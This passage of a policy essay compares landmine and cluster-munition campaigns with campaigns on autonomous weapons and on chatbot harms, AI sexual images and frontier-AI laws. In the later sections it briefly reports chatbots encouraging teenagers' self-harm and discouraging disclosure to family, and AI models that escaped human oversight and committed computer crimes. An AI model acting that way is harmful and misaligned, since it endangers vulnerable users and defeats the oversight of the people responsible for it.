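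Fruet (2026) notes in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that the treaty's members held a review conference in Laos in the autumn of 2026. Laos still has unexploded submunitions from the American bombing, so there were few places where delegates could see more clearly why the treaty exists. In August, before the conference, Yusupov (2026) had reported in the same publication on new threats of states buying cluster munitions and of the weapons spreading.

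### Why the victims did not prevail

Campaigners used many of their old methods against the withdrawals. On 17 June 2025 Channareth handed an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates to Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese ambassador and then the treaty's president, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). At least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition, and campaigners hung a protest banner on the Broken Chair in Geneva. In December 2025 they published the casualty figures for 2024 and presented the rise as a reason to defend the treaty.

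Part of the problem was timing. All three Baltic parliaments had voted to leave before Channareth delivered the appeal, and the three states gave notice ten days after it. The new casualty figures came out on 1 December, less than four weeks before the Baltic withdrawals took effect. Channareth also gave the appeal to a diplomat who already supported the treaty, whereas the Ban Advocates had spent much of their time with the delegations that had doubts. But an earlier appeal might not have done better, because the governments already knew that mines maim civilians when they decided to leave.

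Campaigners could not rebut the governments' argument with casualty figures either. Most of the people counted lived in Myanmar, Syria and other distant countries, and armed groups or armies outside the treaty had laid many of the mines. A Finnish or Polish minister could reply that a disciplined army would mark its minefields and clear them after a war. Campaigners had defeated the same argument in the 1990s, but most of the governments they were addressing then did not expect to be invaded. The mines that Finland and Poland planned to make had not yet hurt anyone, so campaigners had to argue from what other armies' mines had done.

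Ukrainian civilians killed by Russian mines, missiles and soldiers were at least as visible to people in Vilnius or Helsinki as amputees in Cambodia. Campaigners saw these deaths as a reason for nobody to use mines, while the departing governments saw in them what a Russian invasion would do to their own people. Both sides could appeal to sympathy for civilians, but governments were bound to give most weight to their own.

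Not every threatened state has abandoned the bans. Norway also borders Russia, and it has stayed in both treaties. Its border with Russia is short and far to the north, but Norway had also led the cluster munition negotiations, so leaving would have been more embarrassing for it than for most states. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict. Its long history of casualties from mines and submunitions on its own land may have influenced that decision more than photographs from abroad. But Ukraine has had thousands of casualties from Russian mines, and its government still wants to be free to lay its own.

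## What happened when the model was applied to autonomous weapons?

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the closest test of whether the landmine model works without visible victims. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many of the organisations that had campaigned against mines and cluster munitions joined the effort and went to the same forum, the CCW. At the start, however, they could point to almost no one who had been hurt by such a weapon. By November 2026, about a hundred governments supported binding rules or were open to them, but there was still no treaty.

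### Old campaigners, new arguments

Specialists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, three years before Human Rights Watch called for a ban. In 2012 ten organisations, several of them from the landmine campaign, formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Horowitz and Macdonald, *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, 2017). Its leaders included Jody Williams and Human Rights Watch's Mary Wareham, both veterans of the mine ban. The campaign launched publicly in April 2013, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*, and sought a preventive ban. By 2024 the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, had more than 250 member organisations in over 70 countries.

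The campaign's early arguments resembled those against mines. Campaigners said that a machine could not tell a civilian from a soldier, or judge whether the military value of an attack justified the likely civilian deaths, so using the weapons would break the laws of war. They had no photographs of victims. Instead, the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI and shared the campaign's aims without joining it, produced *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film about small drones that hunt people. Thousands of AI researchers and other experts signed open letters.

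The campaign's demands changed over time. In 2017 it wanted a CCW protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots*. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it asked for a ban that would also "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Human Rights Watch has since proposed a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack such control or that target people, and regulate all others so that humans stay in control of them. By 2024 campaigners were also speaking of "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data that a machine acts on.

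### Where the comparison with mines broke down

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against mines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it was copying methods that did not suit its subject. Mines take off feet and lasers blind, but an autonomous weapon might fire a bullet or drop a bomb, so no one can tell from the wound who or what chose the target.

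Autonomous weapons are also hard to recognise as a category. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and soldiers may use it only for some tasks. From the outside, an autonomous drone can look exactly like one with a remote pilot. Armies already have at least one weapon that fits the definition, the Israeli Harpy, but few people would picture it on hearing the words "killer robot". The Harpy flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar.

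The name "killer robots" attracted journalists, who routinely illustrated their stories with the Terminator, but it also let opponents say that diplomats were debating science fiction. In the 1970s, diplomats had likewise treated blinding lasers as weapons of the future, which made a ban seem less urgent.

Rosert and Sauer pointed out that an autonomous weapon does not necessarily break the legal rule of distinction. If the technology improves, such a weapon may tell soldiers from civilians better than human soldiers do. It does lack meaningful human control, but no treaty yet required that.

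Horowitz and Macdonald had raised some of the same problems three years earlier. They also argued that governments are reluctant to give up a weapon before they know how useful it will be, especially if a rival may keep it, and they considered this potentially the most important problem. By the 1990s armies had other ways of doing what mines did, but autonomous weapons might stop a swarm of missiles faster than any human crew could, or keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link.

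They also thought that governments would have to agree on a definition before they could agree on a ban. This obstacle now looks less serious. In the cluster munition talks, governments committed to a treaty in February 2007 but did not settle what a cluster munition was until May 2008. The CCW's experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026.

Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to make three changes:

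- Argue from human dignity. If it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide who dies, better sensors will not make it right.
- Ask for a legal duty to keep humans in control, which would apply to every weapon, instead of a ban on a category that nobody can draw clearly.
- Stay in the CCW but challenge its consensus rule, which is a custom and not a requirement of the convention.

They thought it too early to leave the CCW, because only 30 of its members supported a ban and no government had come forward to lead.

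### What does the public object to?

Part of the case for the dignity argument was that it would provoke a stronger, more visceral public reaction. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested public attitudes with an experiment on 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-backed force in Nigeria whose commander planned to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose remote pilot would choose the target, or one whose computer program would choose it. The researchers varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and asked which drone the commander should use.

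| What participants read about the risk | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7 per cent |
| The same for both drones | 2.0 times | about 13 per cent |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | about 60 per cent |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times, possibly by chance | about 65 per cent |

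The shares below the first row are approximate and were calculated from the odds. People overwhelmingly opposed the autonomous drone until they learned that it was somewhat less likely to kill the wrong person, and then most of them preferred it. Another 300 people, who read nothing about the risk, guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one 37 per cent. Much of the initial opposition therefore seems to come from a belief that the machine would make more mistakes. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference.

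Dignity mattered less. A month later, 836 of the participants answered questions about it, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those most concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many people set the concern aside when the piloted drone was even modestly more dangerous to civilians. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and being killed by a piloted one.

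Some people still objected on moral grounds. In the same survey, 41 per cent called killing by the program less ethical, and one participant in the experiment wrote that killing should be done "by human hands". In a 2020 Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of those who opposed autonomous weapons thought the weapons would cross a moral line. People may share the intuition behind the dignity argument without putting it in those terms. The experiment also covered only Americans, who were choosing how to carry out a strike and were not asked about a treaty.

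Rosendorf and his colleagues recommend combining the two arguments, because the fear of accidents persuades more people now but could fade as the technology improves. Campaigners against cluster munitions gained a great deal when researchers measured how often the M85 failed in the field. Similar measurements of autonomous weapons could help opponents of a ban.

### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. After three years of informal meetings, they set up a group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017 with a mandate to discuss the subject and report back. In June 2019 the campaign warned that states wanting a treaty would "move down another path" if the forum remained "all talk and no action" (Human Rights Watch 2019).

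At the end of 2021, Britain, India, Russia and the United States were among the states that used the consensus rule to block progress in the expert group on autonomous weapons, according to the charity UNA-UK. The review conference that followed agreed only to continue the talks.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to negotiate new law by 2026. The expert group took on a slightly stronger mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by that year. Several governments also held regional conferences, and Austria organised one called "Humanity at the Crossroads", which Stop Killer Robots, in *CCW GGE Meeting, 26-30 August 2024* (2024), described as a landmark. In autumn 2024 the UN General Assembly opened informal talks in New York, where states outside the CCW could take part. But Stop Killer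 Robots complained in *CCW Annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 13-15 November 2024* (2024) that a few states, most of them with an interest in developing the weapons, had kept a mandate for negotiations out of the Assembly's resolution.

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Their report describes the weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable. Human Rights Watch still thought the report was a good enough basis for negotiations.

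### The last night in Geneva

The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Four of the seven had belonged to the core group that drafted the cluster munition treaty. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines instead, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia argued that existing law covered the weapons. The legal news site Jurist reports that halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

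Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording of the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets around all its operative parts. On Friday afternoon a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood. At about two on Saturday morning the draft on screen contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer specified a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected even to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept it. By half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

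Under the final mandate, the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold, writing for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, says the process gives Russia and the United States a veto. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

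Thöni has a point, since the experts may now draft a whole instrument, not just its elements. But the precedent is discouraging. In 2007 the CCW's members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, a firmer verb than "elaborate", and four years later they had still not reached an agreement.

### How did Rosert and Sauer's advice fare?

The advice to ask for human control has worked best. The campaign still wants prohibitions, but it now also calls for a general duty to keep humans in control, and governments have become much more willing to support a binding text.

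| Date | States | Position counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 30 | For a ban (CCW members only) |
| December 2021 | 66, then New Zealand | For a new binding instrument |
| November 2024 | more than 120 | For negotiating a binding instrument |
| August 2026 | 130 | For a binding instrument |
| September 2026 | 76 | Ready to move to negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 | For negotiating a binding instrument, or open to it |

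These figures are not directly comparable, because the campaigners counted different things. Some of the growth must come from the softer demand, since a government can support "an instrument" without promising to give up any weapon. The spread of drones in Ukraine and elsewhere probably alarmed some governments too. Still, dozens of states came to support binding rules even though campaigners had no hospital records or casualty surveys like those the mine campaign had.

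The dignity argument won over allies more than opponents. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, described life-and-death decisions by algorithm in November 2026 as a "moral red line" and said better technology could not fix the problem. In September, the experts cut the reference to ethics, among other passages. They also narrowed the text from all of international law to the laws of war, which leaves out human rights law, one of the argument's legal foundations. These changes are weak evidence against the argument itself, because one or two determined governments can remove almost anything when decisions require consensus.

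Nobody has yet tried the third piece of advice, although enough states may support it. Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) explains how it could work. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member may propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other members for their views. If a majority, currently 65 states, agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. By September, 70 members had said they supported moving to negotiations, but some of them might hesitate to sign a proposal meant to bypass Russia and the United States.

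### Why did they stay so long, and what would it take to leave?

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference. On autonomous weapons, review conferences ended without opening negotiations in 2016, 2021 and 2026. In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (World Politics Review, January 2022), Charli Carpenter explained why the first ten years passed without a treaty. She wrote that campaigners used the CCW to meet sympathetic diplomats and recruit governments for a treaty elsewhere, and did not expect to persuade the states with a veto. The pandemic then closed the corridors and cafés where much of that work happens. Campaigners also disagreed about what was wrong with the weapons, and the harm was still largely speculative.

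Carpenter thought the failure of 2021 had cleared the way for a treaty and predicted that governments would next meet about one outside Geneva, but they kept meeting there for almost five more years. She had also said that a government with the commitment and money to host separate negotiations was still missing. President Macron of France had said he was "dead against" the weapons, and German coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013, but neither country took the lead. Norway, which had led on cluster munitions, and Canada, which had led on mines, were relatively quiet when Rosert and Sauer wrote.

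The value of the weapons is now a more likely reason for the delay than a shortage of supporters. Norway announced the Oslo process when only 25 states had signed the Swedish declaration, about a quarter of the number that supported the campaign against autonomous weapons in November 2026. Some governments that want rules also expect to need autonomous drones, and may hesitate to accept limits that Russia does not. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would also leave out some of the leading developers. Carpenter answers, as defenders of the mine ban do, that a clear rule changes the behaviour even of states that reject it.

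Negotiations outside the CCW would need a host, a deadline, and a rule that lets a large majority decide. The sponsors could use the experts' text as a first draft and restore what Russia and the United States had removed. They would also have to settle early whether to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, which the campaign wants and the experts did not address. The General Assembly could also mandate negotiations by vote, but it passed up the chance in 2024. The campaign has said it cares more about starting negotiations than about where they take place. In 2006 Norway issued its invitation to talks on cluster munitions before that year's CCW conference had closed. Reports of the last day of the November 2026 conference mention no government doing the same.

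### Are there victims now?

The CCW also failed on mines and cluster munitions, which had thousands of victims, so the absence of victims does not by itself explain its failure on autonomous weapons. Victims would probably have helped, if at all, by persuading a government to lead others out of the CCW. It is hard to judge whether they would have, because the parties governing Norway had already promised to act on cluster munitions before the war in Lebanon began.

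Meanwhile, software plays a larger part in killing than it did. The campaign's August briefing states that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and cites press reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. NPR reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that by the UN's count drones of all kinds caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. In most of these cases a person still approved the attack. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used.

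These people are certainly victims, but they are harder to describe as victims of autonomous weapons. When a program suggests a target and an officer approves it, the weapon falls outside the usual definition, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have prevented the death. The campaign can use such cases to show where the technology is heading. Opponents can reply that the remedy is better officers or enforcement of existing law.

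Stop Killer Robots did not name or quote anyone injured by an autonomous weapon in its November 2024 statement to the CCW or its August 2026 briefing. The statement lists technology experts, Nobel laureates and faith leaders among the supporters of a treaty. The campaign's website, which carries *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, has a "Real stories" section that features people working against the automation of violence, where the landmine campaign would have featured survivors.

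Campaigners could invite survivors of drone strikes to Geneva, as Handicap International once brought the Ban Advocates, but these survivors usually cannot know whether a pilot or a program chose the target. They can describe the explosion and its consequences. Sladjan Vučković, one of the Ban Advocates, also knew which weapon had injured him, because he had been trying to clear it. The army that launched a drone may have a record of how the target was chosen, but it has little reason to publish it.

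## Who are the visible victims of general-purpose AI, and what have their campaigns won?

The best-known victims of general-purpose AI are teenagers who died or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and people, mostly women and girls, whose faces were used in AI-made sexual images. Unlike most survivors of drone strikes, these victims and their families know which product they are complaining about. Parents have read the conversations on their children's phones, and the people depicted in the images have seen the images themselves.

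By December 2026, victims of sexual images had helped win a federal law in the United States. Bereaved parents had helped win state laws on chatbots, but no federal one. California, New York and Illinois had also passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, although campaigners had no victims of those risks to present.

### The parents in the Senate

On 16 September 2025 three parents testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). A Texas mother, appearing as Jane Doe, said that chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters, had encouraged her autistic son to injure himself. By then he was living in a residential treatment centre. Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, had lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, after he became attached to a chatbot on the same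 service. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had, and had discouraged Adam from letting his family find out.

Doe wanted safety tests and outside certification before companies released AI products to children. She also wanted families to be able to take their cases to open court, because Character.AI had forced her into arbitration under a contract that limited its liability to $100. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Garcia compared chatbots with cars before seat belts and left the remedy to Congress. Hawley had invited the companies, but none sent a representative.

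In October Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. The bill would also make companies verify users' ages, require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Garcia, the Raines and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to Senate committee leaders before the vote, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). On 30 April 2026 parents watched the Judiciary Committee approve the bill, according to Hawley's office. The vote was 22–0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

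The evidence that the parents influenced this vote is fairly good. Hawley read families' accounts to the committee and called the bill a response to such cases. Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat at the 2025 hearing, said that when parents told their stories, "an issue far away came close to home". But he was explaining the committee's unanimous vote on children's online safety some years earlier, so the parents were speaking to senators who already largely agreed with them. Hawley also had another reason to act. A month before the hearing, Reuters had published internal Meta rules that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, and he had opened an investigation.

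Congress has not passed a law on chatbots, despite the agreement in committee. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a competing bill days before the April vote. The two chambers also disagree about children's online safety more broadly. In June the House passed a package by 267 votes to 117 that omitted the "duty of care" senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved its own version in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

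Some of the campaign's imagery resembles the landmine campaign's. In February 2026, an installation in Los Angeles displayed photographs of 50 dead children on giant smartphones (pictured in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The organisers blamed online harm in general, so the display did not single out one product as the Broken Chair in Geneva does.

### What California signed and what it vetoed

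Garcia had more success in California, where she campaigned for a bill on companion chatbots by Steve Padilla, a state senator. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, as SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, remind minors every three hours to take a break, and try to keep sexually explicit images from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Padilla often cited the death of Garcia's son. He had introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued Character.AI, so the later Senate hearing could not have inspired it.

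On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. This would have partly reversed the burden of proof, as the organisers of the cluster munition talks had done. Newsom said the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

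The demands at the Senate hearing went further than the laws and bills that followed.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and certification before release | Jane Doe | In neither SB 243 nor the GUARD Act |
| Access to the courts | Jane Doe | SB 243 lets injured people sue |
| Limits on companion chatbots for minors | Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media | A ban in the GUARD Act; safeguards in SB 243 |
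| Notice that a chatbot is not human, and no posing as a therapist | Mitch Prinstein, American Psychological Association | Disclosure of both facts in the GUARD Act; of the first in SB 243 |
| Withdraw GPT-4o unless it is safe | Matthew Raine | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing low use |

Companies also helped shape the laws. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some key products. Some child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it.

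### What lawsuits have changed

The companies responded to the lawsuits sooner than legislators did. The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company published a post that day about safeguards it hoped to improve. FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence* reports that just before the Senate hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect users who were minors and to let parents set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT. It introduced parental controls later in September. In October Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The timing suggests the families' pressure mattered, although the companies also faced regulators and bad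 publicity.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The settlement ended some of the first prominent lawsuits of this kind before a jury could decide whether a chatbot had caused a death.

In January, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, five sets of private plaintiffs and eight state attorneys general filed more suits. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially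 to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A state may be able to prove that a claim was false without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, it said he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Garcia's case, the defence argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Garcia told the Senate that the court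 had so far rejected that argument.

Chatbots have so many users that it is difficult to infer a cause from individual deaths. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of them, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide in a year even if the product had no effect on them, and some would have talked to it beforehand. If ChatGPT raised that risk by 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 more deaths a year, which nobody could detect by looking at individual cases.

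The transcripts are better evidence than the order of events alone. They can show that a chatbot encouraged a teenager or gave him dangerous information, much as a missing foot pointed surgeons to a mine. But a mine is enough to cause the injury by itself, while suicide usually has several causes. A transcript cannot show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. Lawyers do not have to rule out the other causes. In California, they generally need to persuade a jury that the product was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

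Researchers have mostly measured what chatbots write, which is easier to study than its effect on users. Torney told the Senate that when Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine tested Meta's chatbot with accounts posing as 14-year-olds, only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help. In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but the chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. These tests found defects in the products but did not measure how many people those defects harm.

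Studies of users have other weaknesses. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 adults, those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students' accounts are no easier to verify than the parents', but they suggest that a ban could also lead to deaths.

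No ethical trial could expose suicidal teenagers to harmful replies. The best alternative would probably be to link companies' conversation logs with health records, but the companies control the logs. Torney added in written answers after the hearing that the companies' terms of service create legal uncertainty for independent testers (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, 2025).

Some critics accept that chatbots can be dangerous but oppose broad bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns of a moral panic. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Civil liberties groups have called the GUARD Act's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

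### Victims of AI-made sexual images

Causation is much less of a problem with sexual images, because the image itself is the injury. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into nudes, and shared them. Berry's mother needed almost nine months and the help of Senator Cruz's office to get Snapchat to remove them. Francesca Mani, also 14, went through something similar at her school in New Jersey.

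Both girls campaigned with Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar for the Take It Down Act. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These provisions closely match what had gone wrong for Berry, so her influence on the law is easier to trace than the parents' influence on any chatbot law.

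Her story was not enough to pass the law at first. The girls publicly supported the bill when Cruz introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December, but the House let it lapse. Melania Trump took up the cause in March 2025. The House then passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snap also supported it. The victims were the same in both years, so the First Lady's support and a new Congress probably explain why the bill passed the second time.

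Digital rights groups objected that people could use the removal rule to censor lawful material. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works with victims of such images, welcomed the criminal penalties but shared this concern.

The law covers people who publish images and platforms that host them, but not the models that make them. This gap became obvious around the start of 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale.

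### Laws without victims

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, mainly incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois later passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

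Instead of victims, supporters of these laws had expert warnings and, eventually, the agreement of some companies. The warnings alone were not enough. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Several large companies opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. The new bill required much less, and Anthropic endorsed it.

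Newsom twice rejected a strong bill and signed a weaker one, once on catastrophic risk and once on companion chatbots. Only the chatbot bills had bereaved parents behind them. Two pairs of bills in one state are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that victims made him more willing to accept strict rules. The victims may have helped him and the legislature to act sooner, since Padilla's bill became law within nine months.

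Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support a federal bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In June 2026 she and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft.

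Other incidents that summer strengthened the case. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to senators to demand binding safety standards. The letter cited whistleblowers and AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. The victims of those crimes included companies, but the letter named no injured person.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI by 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of them has passed. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

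| Law or bill | Victims in the campaign | What it regulates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Berry, Mani | Publishing and hosting intimate images | Federal law, 2025 |
| SB 243 | Garcia | Companion chatbots | California law, 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Garcia, the Raines and other parents | Mainly companion chatbots for minors | Through committee, April 2026 |
| SB 53, RAISE Act | None | Developers of the most powerful models | State laws, 2025 |
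| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | None | The most advanced models | Proposals, December 2026 |

### How far do the victims' rules reach?

The rules that victims have won or come close to winning cover particular products and injuries. They specify what a companion chatbot must do when a child mentions suicide, or how quickly a platform must remove an image, but leave companies free to train and release more powerful models. Victims have asked for more, as Doe did in calling for tests and certification before release. But legislators seem to have found it easier to agree on remedies for the injury they had just heard about, and companies had less reason to resist rules that left most of their business alone.

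The narrow rules could still lead to broader ones. Hawley and his Democratic ally Richard Blumenthal, who both sponsored the GUARD Act, have also pressed for a vote on a wider AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Schiff, the author of the MONITOR Act, is also the lead co-sponsor of a bill on children and chatbots. Common Sense Media signed the September letter on catastrophic risks. The eight attorneys general complain about both harm to children and AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa's suit has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Parents' stories may therefore be drawing politicians and courts into questions that no parent raised. Sponsors of broader bills could also be taking up children's safety because it is popular.

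All of these laws and bills are American, and the parents asked the Senate for American rules, not for the international AI treaty that some campaigners propose. But the products are available in many other countries. Mathias Habib, who died at 15, was from Rabieh, Lebanon. His father, Charbel, blames ChatGPT and has joined the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports.

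## Which causes of success carry over to limits on general-purpose AI?

Some advocates of an international agreement on AI cite the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent. They include the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, the organisers who launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. Its more than 300 prominent signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers argue that the mine treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons show that middle powers (countries with some influence that are not superpowers) and civil society can together produce binding law even when the largest military powers refuse to join.

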